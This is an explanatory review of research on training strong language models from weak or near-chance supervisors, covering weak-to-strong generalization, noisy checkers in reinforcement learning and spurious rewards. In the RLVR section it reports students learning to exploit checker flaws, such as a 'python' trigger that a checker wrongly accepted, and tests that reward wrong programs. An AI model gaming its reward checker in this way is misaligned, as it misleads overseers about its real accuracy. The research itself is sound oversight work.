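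Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the range for features whose variances fall off as a power law. The student improves for every m below the number of features, for m in a single interval, or for m in two separate intervals, depending on how fast the variances fall and how noisy the teacher's data are. This is consistent with Wu and Sahai's finding about identical models, which concerns a jump from near-guessing to near-perfect accuracy, while the range here covers error reductions of any size.

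In a second model, the student has more features than the teacher, and the result depends on whether labels or features are scarcer. If labels are scarcer, the student again improves only when m is within a limited range. If features are scarcer, the student improves only when it has enough features, and extra labels help. The scarcer resource filters out the teacher's errors, so the paper calls it an active bottleneck.

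Zeinalpour and Najafi cite evidence from a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues of language models trained on other models' outputs. Beyond some point, more examples from the teacher made the student overfit to the teacher and lose its advantage, even when the student was much larger.

The theory covers numerical predictions and squared error, so it doesn't give a safe number of yes-or-no labels for a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy. A developer couldn't find the best number of labels by checking how well the student agrees with its teacher, because agreement keeps rising as the student copies more of the teacher's errors.

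## Large language models supervised by the smallest models of their family

Pretrained language models start a task with far more knowledge than the linear students in these theories. Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, which share a general architecture but differ in size. The supervisors' pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model before finetuning, ranged from about a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's.

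The first task used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers. In the second, the supervisor labeled 50,000 chess puzzles with its predicted best move, and the student learned to predict that move. The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

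| Task | PGR with the smallest supervisors | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 | PGR rises |
| Chess | Close to 0 | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1 | PGR stays low |

The PGR could exceed 0.4 in chess when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, but in reward modelling it almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the size gap was small.

### Small supervisors are not always near chance

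Every supervisor first learned its task from correct labels, so even a tiny model could do well on an easy task. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a supervisor of only 0.5 billion parameters, the supervisor separated the two classes almost perfectly on four of the 25 datasets. A finetuned supervisor can also start out more accurate than its student. Goel and colleagues give the example of a student that starts at 60 percent accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70 percent and ends at 75 percent.

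Burns and colleagues plotted the accuracies for each language dataset but did not tabulate them, and they replaced the datasets' names with numbers for confidentiality. Readers therefore can't tell which tasks had supervisors near 50 percent accuracy. The main results are medians over all 22 datasets, which could hide tasks where the supervisor did no better than chance. The paper gives 60 percent accuracy as an example of "very bad" labels.

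For reward modelling, the published numbers put a floor under the supervisors' accuracy. The graph in Burns and colleagues' peer-reviewed version covers accuracies from 60 to 72 percent. If a student scored at least 60, its ceiling was at most 72 and its PGR was at most 0.2, then its supervisor must have scored at least

(60 − 0.2 × 72)/0.8 = 57 percent.

The poor results there don't require a supervisor at 51 percent.

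In chess, random guessing is right far less than half the time. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random move has about a 3 percent chance of being right, so even a supervisor with 10 percent accuracy would be well above chance.

The language results show that very small supervisors can improve much larger students, but they don't show what happens when the supervisor is only 51 percent accurate. Even if the PGR were still 0.2 at that accuracy, a student with a 90 percent ceiling would reach only 58.8 percent.

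### Rewarding the student for confidence

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary finetuning gave a median PGR of about 0.25 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 0.8 by adding an auxiliary confidence loss. If the supervisor were 60 percent accurate and the ceiling were 90 percent, the student's accuracy would rise from about 67.5 to nearly 84 percent.

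The loss for each example is

(1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w is the supervisor's. The rounded answer f̂ is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target. The first term rewards agreement with the supervisor, and the second rewards the student for being more confident in its own answer. Together they are equivalent to training on the blended target

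(1 − α) × f_w + α × f̂.

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student predicts "yes", and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training then pushes the student towards "yes" even though the supervisor predicts "no".

Burns and colleagues increased α from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learned the task from the weak labels. It reached 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold so that half the examples in each batch were above it, which relies on knowing that the classes are balanced.

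Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels. Early stopping also helped them less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping at the best moment added about 5 percentage points to the PGR, compared with about 15 in ordinary training. The method slightly hurt smaller students and didn't help on every dataset.

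Training the student partly on its own yes-or-no predictions could be risky when the supervisor is near chance. If a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy has well-calibrated probabilities, almost all of them are close to one half. With a weight α of 0.75 on the student's predictions, the target is then about 0.875 whenever the student leans towards "yes" and about 0.125 whenever it leans towards "no". Training would mostly strengthen the student's early guesses, whether or not they were right.

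### Several small steps in chess

Because chess students did well with supervisors close to their own size, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labeled new puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

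With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it had levelled off with direct supervision. The PGR improved most for the largest students. Each intermediate model could add its own information about chess to the labels, so the final student wasn't relying only on information from the first supervisor.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Without bootstrapping, a wider gap between the models had not lowered the PGR in either setting.

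### When to discard uncertain labels

Burns and colleagues also tried training only on the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent, both in chess and on the language tasks.

For yes-or-no tasks, one possible explanation is the count of effective clean labels. At 60 percent accuracy, n labels are as informative as 0.04n clean ones. If the student keeps only the most confident tenth, those labels must be about 82 percent accurate to match the full set. At 75 percent accuracy, the full set is equivalent to 0.25n clean labels. A tenth of the labels can't be worth more than 0.1n, even if all are correct, so discarding the rest loses information.

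Near chance, filtering could help even more. Suppose a supervisor is right 60 percent of the time on the tenth of inputs where it is most confident and 50 percent of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 51 percent, so all its labels are worth 0.0004n. The confident tenth alone is worth 0.1 × 0.04n = 0.004n, ten times as much. For this to help, the supervisor's confidence would have to track its accuracy, and the student would have to generalize to inputs on which the supervisor is at chance. The calculation also assumes that errors are random flips, which a model's errors usually are not.

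### Replications with open models

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. After excluding four datasets that every model had mastered, they found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above zero on all 21 others. They calculated PGR from how well each model ranked positive examples above negative ones, rather than from its accuracy.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The models may have been too close in size for the loss to help much, since Burns and colleagues also found little effect at a similar gap. EleutherAI then used the trained student's answers as labels for a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this once more, but the new students weren't consistently better. Discarding labels that disagreed with a simple classifier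 on the student's features gave worse results than ordinary training.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, chosen because it performed better than chance, to supervise one with 4 billion parameters. On a task of judging chat replies, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of AI agents then found a method with a PGR of 0.97 in five days.

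The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. The correct answers therefore guided the search for a method, and a developer with only weak labels would not have that guidance. The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics and computer code, while another worked for mathematics but not code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within noise.

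That method combines the supervisor's labels with the student's own initial opinions, according to how reliable the supervisor seems on each kind of example. Suppose the student initially puts the odds of "yes" at 4 to 1, and a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy says "no". Bayes' rule changes the odds to 4 × 0.49/0.51, or about 3.8 to 1. With a supervisor this weak, the student would learn mostly from its own initial opinions.

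### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) selects labels with a small neural network instead of the teacher's stated confidence. This network, the trust function, uses the teacher's internal activity just after the teacher answers to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

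Besides weak labels, the method needs examples with known answers to train the trust function. For general-knowledge questions, these examples came from a different test than the student's training questions. For chess, they were other puzzles from the same collection. A developer with 50,000 solved puzzles could train the student on them directly, so the method is more useful when correct answers exist only for a related task.

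The table gives accuracies in percent. Its PGR column, calculated from these accuracies, refers to unfiltered labels.

| Task and models | Teacher | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 0.83 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 0.97 |
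| Chess, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.38 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 0.94 |

The general-knowledge teachers were well above chance. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score a little over 25 percent.

PGR can be misleading, as the first row shows. The OLMo2 student reached a PGR of 0.83 with unfiltered labels, but it would have had a PGR of 0.81 without any training, and training improved its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's accuracy. By their measure, unfiltered labels recovered 12 percent of the possible improvement and trusted labels recovered 96 percent.

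In mathematics, the teacher scored 4.3 percent on the competition problems in the final test. But it labeled a different set of problems for the student, and about 69 percent of the labels that the filter kept were right, so the low test score doesn't mean that the student learned from labels that were almost all wrong.

The 6.9 percent accuracy in chess may also understate how useful the labels were. At that accuracy, 50,000 unfiltered labels would include about 3,450 correct ones. Training on all 50,000 brought a 4-billion-parameter student to 27 percent accuracy, while training on 5,000 correct labels alone brought it to only 4 percent. The wrong moves may have taught the student something useful, such as how to write a move in the expected format. The untrained models' scores of zero suggest that format was a problem.

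But the labels were probably more than 6.9 percent accurate too. If only 6.9 percent were right, giving every label a 6.9 percent chance of being right would produce a mean squared error of 0.069 × 0.931, or 0.064. The trust function's error on its test labels was 0.113, even though its probabilities matched the observed frequencies to within about 2 points on average. A function that well calibrated can't do so much worse than a constant guess, so more than 6.9 percent of its test labels must have been right.

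The largest Qwen3 chess student scored higher with trusted labels than with correct ones, mainly because the filter chose better training puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6 percent. The filter favoured easy puzzles, but this doesn't fully explain the result, since unfiltered labels on an equally easy selection gave only 35.9 percent.

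Another experiment used a chain of Qwen3 models, in which each student became the next teacher. The final student's accuracy rose from 44.1 to 48.2 percent with trusted labels, but only from 38.1 to 39.1 percent with unfiltered labels. Small steps therefore helped much more when each step also removed errors.

Like EleutherAI and Wen and colleagues, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a fixed set of teachers. They did not gradually lower one teacher's accuracy towards chance, so their results don't show how accurate a teacher must be for a student to improve.

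### Why chess and reward modelling went badly

The smallest chess supervisors may have provided too little information. The results of bootstrapping and filtering are consistent with this, since both can make the labels more accurate. In reward modelling, however, a shortage of labels can't be the only problem. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, so training on more labels from the same supervisor made it less accurate.

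Imitating the supervisor's errors would explain that decline, but not most of the missing performance. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the point of highest true accuracy typically raised the PGR in reward modelling by only about 5 percentage points. With that increase, a student with a PGR of 0.1 would still have recovered only about 15 percent of the gap. In chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' moves but were hardly more accurate when the supervisors were the smallest models.

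Finetuning may also have damaged skills that the student already had. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning, a loss that the PGR does not show. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the models were a strong baseline even without finetuning.

Finetuning can cause this kind of damage even when the labels are correct. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles and then tested them on hard ones. The models did about as well as untrained ones, or slightly worse. Poor labels don't always cause damage, though. The OLMo2 student in the table improved slightly on general-knowledge questions after learning from a teacher that was wrong more often than right. To protect what the student learned in pretraining, Burns and colleagues also tried training a classifier on its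 existing features before finetuning the whole model. This did no better than ordinary finetuning, but they did not tune the method carefully.

A student may also lack a usable representation of the task. This seems unlikely in chess, given how well the untrained models played, but fits reward modelling better. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when they gave the ceiling model the same preparation. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought the PGR to about 0.3 to 0.4. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have contained useful hints.

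Weak labels can improve a student's representation too. On a selection of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features was 72 percent accurate. After Burns and colleagues finetuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. This second classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. The student had therefore learned more about the task than its answers showed, but extracting that knowledge required correct labels.

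## Reinforcement learning from a checker that barely tells right answers from wrong ones

The language models in the last section learned from a supervisor's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student writes its own answers, and an automatic checker provides the weak labels by accepting or rejecting them. The checker may be a program that compares the student's result with a known solution, a set of tests for code, or another language model.

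A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, such as a program that fails only in cases the tests don't cover. A false negative is a right answer that it rejects, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that programs comparing final answers err mostly by rejecting right ones, while code tests and language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. The Youden index J accounts for both kinds of mistake by subtracting the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of right answers accepted.

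### Group-normalized updates

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

1. The student writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
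4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the group.

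A perfect checker therefore gives the student no training signal on questions the student never solves. A checker near chance accepts about half of the wrong answers to those questions, so training pushes the student towards some wrong answers and away from others at random.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether a checker's mistakes only slow learning or can change its outcome. They track p, the probability that the student answers a particular question wrongly.

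Right answers earn J more reward than wrong ones on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. Training uses this difference to change the log-odds of a wrong answer, in proportion to p(1 − p), because the group must contain both kinds of answer for a comparison. Converting log-odds back into a probability adds another factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate a, the result is

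rate of change of p = −a × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards zero and the student learns.
- If J is zero, p has no systematic trend and only drifts.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the student unlearns what it knew.

The student must sometimes answer correctly for any of this to happen. At p = 1, there is no right answer to reward.

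Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per group, and randomly flipped the test verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, or two passes through the problems. The table gives the accuracy on 594 other problems, where the model scored 12.8 percent before this training.

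| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse was surprisingly fast for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the software may have contributed by giving no reward to answers over the length limit, which would have lowered J.

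The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ, and σ helps explain why. When the student is wrong 87 percent of the time, a checker with only false negatives accepts few answers, so σ is about 0.19. With only false positives, σ is about 0.44. The equation therefore predicts that learning is initially 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

### Whether noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noisy rewards should eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones as long as J is positive. Their experiments don't establish this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. They say they are agnostic about the final accuracy.

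Even in the equation, the delay depends on the target accuracy. They estimate that a checker with index J makes training take about 1/J times as long, which is 50 times at J = 0.02. But solving the equation for equal false-positive and false-negative rates shows that training takes about 62 times as long as with a perfect checker to get from 50 to 90 percent accuracy, and about 137 times as long to get from 50 to 99 percent.

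Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can change the final accuracy itself. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull of the penalty. Suppose the student starts at 50 percent accuracy and the penalty is weak enough for a perfect checker to raise this to 93 percent. By their equation, a checker with J = 0.02 would raise it only to about 52.5 percent, however long training lasted.

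Experiments with other kinds of noise give mixed results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Reversing all the verdicts in 30 percent of groups, which makes J 0.4, lowered the score by only about 2 points out of 89. At 40 percent, where J is 0.2, the score dropped substantially.

At the same error rate, reversing the verdicts on individual answers lowered scores more than reversing whole groups. With 10 percent noise, the best score was about 86 points for individual answers and 89 for whole groups, compared with 90 for clean rewards, although some of these settings had only two runs. Reversing whole groups leaves 90 percent of groups with no errors, while reversing answers independently leaves only 43 percent of groups of eight error-free. J is the same in both cases, so it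 doesn't fully determine even the speed of learning.

The outcome also depends on the student. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions and brought Qwen2.5-7B to 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so their tolerance of wrong rewards may come partly from pretraining.

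*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample. Its simulated checker accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected either 5 or 45 percent of right ones, depending on the format, so J was 0.75 or 0.35, far above zero. Yet the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3 to 17.6 percent after training. The checker always gave the same verdict on the same answer to a question, so its errors could not average out over repeated attempts.

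### Too little signal in each group

The equation uses average rewards, as if every group were infinitely large. Suppose a checker accepts 51 percent of right answers and 49 percent of wrong ones, so that J is 0.02. Each verdict has a variance of about 0.25. With n right and n wrong answers, the standard error of the difference between their average rewards is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

The standard error of the difference in acceptance rates equals the true difference, 0.02, when a group has 1,250 right answers and 1,250 wrong ones. A group usually has a few dozen answers at most. With four right and four wrong answers, the standard error is 0.35, about 18 times the true difference. The checker accepts more of the right answers in 39 percent of such groups, more of the wrong ones in 34 percent, and equal numbers in the rest.

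Training can average out this noise only if it has enough groups. Two passes through Rad and colleagues' problems, with eight answers per problem in each pass, produce about 164,000 verdicts. At J = 0.02 and with equal error rates, the count of effective clean labels is about 66. The smallest positive J they tested was 0.3, which gives about 15,000. A run at 0.02 would probably have looked much like their run at zero.

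Rad and colleagues compare the random movement to genetic drift, in which chance makes a gene more or less common in a small population. The drift shrinks as groups get larger, in proportion to one over the square root of group size. Near J = 0, drift could change the outcome as well as the speed. If chance makes the right answers to a question so rare that the student stops producing them, the checker can no longer reward them.

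The equation describes one question at a time, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Sharing weights can help if many questions need the same skill, because the student can average out errors across questions. It can also spread a mistake from one question to others.

J may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model checker rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. If it accepted 90 percent of right answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

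The student can cause such a fall itself by learning what the checker wrongly accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained the trigger "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. J can be close to 1 at the start of such a run, because the student hardly ever writes the trigger then. When the trigger worked only 80 percent of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50 percent the student stopped exploiting it.

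### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct for a checker's errors. The backward correction, like Natarajan and colleagues' correction for noisy labels, makes the average the same as it would be without errors. It replaces each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate)/J,

so it needs both error rates. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14.

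The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights an accepted answer by this rate, here 0.2, and a rejected answer by the rate minus 1, here −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong answers an average weight of −J, here −0.7, so on average training discourages wrong answers without directly reinforcing right ones.

Neither correction works with GRPO's usual normalization. Both replace the two possible rewards with two other numbers in the same order. GRPO then subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages as the uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this step and scale the corrected values by a fixed or slowly changing number.

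At J = 0.7, both corrections brought the mathematics scores of several small models close to those from clean rewards. They also protected other skills. Uncorrected noisy rewards cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on school science questions from 73.9 to 43.9 percent, while the corrected runs stayed at about 74 percent. With the format-dependent checker, uncorrected training averaged 17.6 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for the backward correction and 31.9 percent for the forward correction.

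In a test with a real rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck a tenth of the rejected answers. The forward correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 31.6 to 33.7 percent. Rechecking without the correction lowered the score to 30.1 percent.

None of these tests came near J = 0. At J = 0.02 with equal error rates, the backward correction would give each accepted answer 25.5 and each rejected answer −24.5. As in Kearns's method, the correction multiplies the noise by 50 along with the signal, so the student needs as many verdicts as it would without the correction. The forward correction would give smaller values, +0.49 and −0.51, but its average penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.02.

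Estimating the error rates also becomes harder. To measure J with a standard error of 0.01, which is half of J's value, a developer needs about 5,000 answers verified as right and 5,000 verified as wrong. Those answers might be more useful for training. Errors in the estimate matter most for the backward correction, because it divides by J. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates and therefore underestimated J.

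### What an average J can hide

Like average accuracy, average J can be positive even if the supervisor misleads the student on some questions. If J is 0.5 on 52 percent of questions and −0.5 on the rest, it averages 0.02, but a student that learns each question separately will eventually get the questions with negative J wrong.

Even a high J on a single question can be misleading if the checker always accepts the same wrong answer. Suppose 1 percent of a student's answers are the right program, 29 percent are a wrong program that passes the tests, and the rest are programs that fail. The tests accept every right program and 29 percent of the wrong ones, so J is 0.71. But the two accepted programs earn the same reward. If training increases both in proportion until they replace the failing programs, only 3 percent of the student's answers will be right. The tests will then accept everything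 it writes, and J will be zero.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such errors in real tests, with the main analyses preregistered. The experiment used a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem, which catch many mistakes that the original tests miss. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others.

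On 292 new problems, scored with the extra tests, the runs trained with the stricter reward averaged only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests. The 95 percent upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the effect small. During training, however, the students with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward, so their rewards overstated how well they were doing.

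False positives were concentrated on certain problems. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 problems that had such programs, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 2.1 percent on the other problems. An audit found that about half of these false positives were actually wrong. Many others failed because of faults in the extra tests.

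In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. This happened even though the original tests distinguished right from wrong programs fairly well on average.

The harm may have stayed small because training mostly reinforced mistakes that the student already made. Among accepted programs, most of the characteristic wrong outputs were about as common from untrained models as from trained ones. The share of false positives also didn't grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test for growth was weak in one of them. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

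Zhang's check of the untrained model predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check requires a second, stricter set of tests, which a developer whose only checker is near chance would not have.

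## When the student's pretraining does the work of the labels

Some Qwen models improve even when their rewards are random. Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so the improvement must come from something the model already knew. A student that does well after training on labels with 51 percent accuracy could also be relying on what it already knew, and its score alone would not show whether it was.

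### How a prior replaces labels

Pretraining gives the student a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to different rules before it is trained on any labels. A model pretrained on thousands of film reviews assigns a high probability to "positive" meaning that the reviewer liked the film, and a low probability to it meaning that the review has an even number of words.

Suppose pretraining leaves eight equally likely candidate concepts. One is the true concept, and each of the others disagrees with it on half of all inputs. The supervisor's labels flip at random and have an edge γ of 0.01. On an input where the truth and a rival disagree, the label matches the truth with probability 0.51. After n such inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the rival has matched at least as many labels to e^(−2nγ²). Requiring this to be at most δ/k for each of k candidates gives

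n ≥ ln(k/δ)/(2γ²).

For k = 8 and δ = 0.01, this is about 33,400 labels. Only half of all inputs distinguish the right concept from a given rival, so the student needs twice as many labels, about 67,000, to pick the right concept with 99 percent confidence, whereas ten would be enough if every label were correct.

A student that starts from scratch with a million rules and tolerates a 5 percent error needs about 1.8 million labels by the same method, or 28 times as many. Reducing a million candidates to eight accounts for only a factor of 2.8, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Pretraining saves labels here mainly by eliminating rules that are almost correct, which accounts for the other factor of 10. A rule with 5 percent error differs from the truth on only one input in 20, so most labels don't help to rule it out.

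When the candidates are not equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two of them by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, in favour of whichever matches each label on which they differ. On average, the true candidate matches one more label than its rival in every 100, so the odds in its favour typically double every 1,700 labels. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth therefore have the same effect as about 17,000 labels. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the truth, the student typically needs about 17,000 labels to reach even odds. With only 1,000 labels, the evidence typically changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the student's answers depend almost entirely on its prior.

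### Prompts with wrong labels

Language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much the labels in these examples matter. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and usually put 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

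In a smaller test, every label was wrong. The examples still provided 92 to 100 percent of their usual benefit in three of four combinations of model and task type. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10 points but was still better than without examples.

Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. For models that predict the label directly, replacing the label names with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. The examples seem to have helped the models recognize the task, which they then did using what they already knew. But some of the models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not make them much worse.

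Larger models are more influenced by the labels in their prompts. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. When every label was reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, far below chance, so the model was mostly following the reversed labels. Small models' answers hardly changed, and the accuracy of the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to chance.

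Instruction tuning mattered as well as size. With reversed labels, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31 percent, but versions finetuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the label names with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint about the task, and the instruction-tuned versions then did better than the originals. Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn from examples, but it had strengthened their reliance on the meaning of the labels even more.

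Results for newer small models conflict. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) always replaced each correct answer with the same wrong one and found that every model it tested could learn the new answers, including several with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot flip the meanings of labels. The two papers used different tasks and label schemes, so whether a small model can override its prior may depend on the task.

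None of these prompts resembles a supervisor near chance. A supervisor with 51 percent accuracy would label 16.3 of 32 examples correctly on average, compared with 16 for coin tosses. A student could hardly benefit from that difference, even if it used every label perfectly.

### Rewards that carry no information

Training uses far more feedback than a prompt can hold, but pretraining can still explain most of the result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, described in the last section, and replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

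| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The equation based on J predicts no systematic change when a coin toss decides the rewards, and a decline when only wrong answers earn them. The gains therefore can't come from information in the rewards about which answers are correct.

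The results also depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with wrong-answer rewards, but Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all these models' training data cutoffs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with any reward other than the correct one.

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

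Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect, raising its score to 64.4 percent without training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2 percent, because that model was less accurate when it used code.

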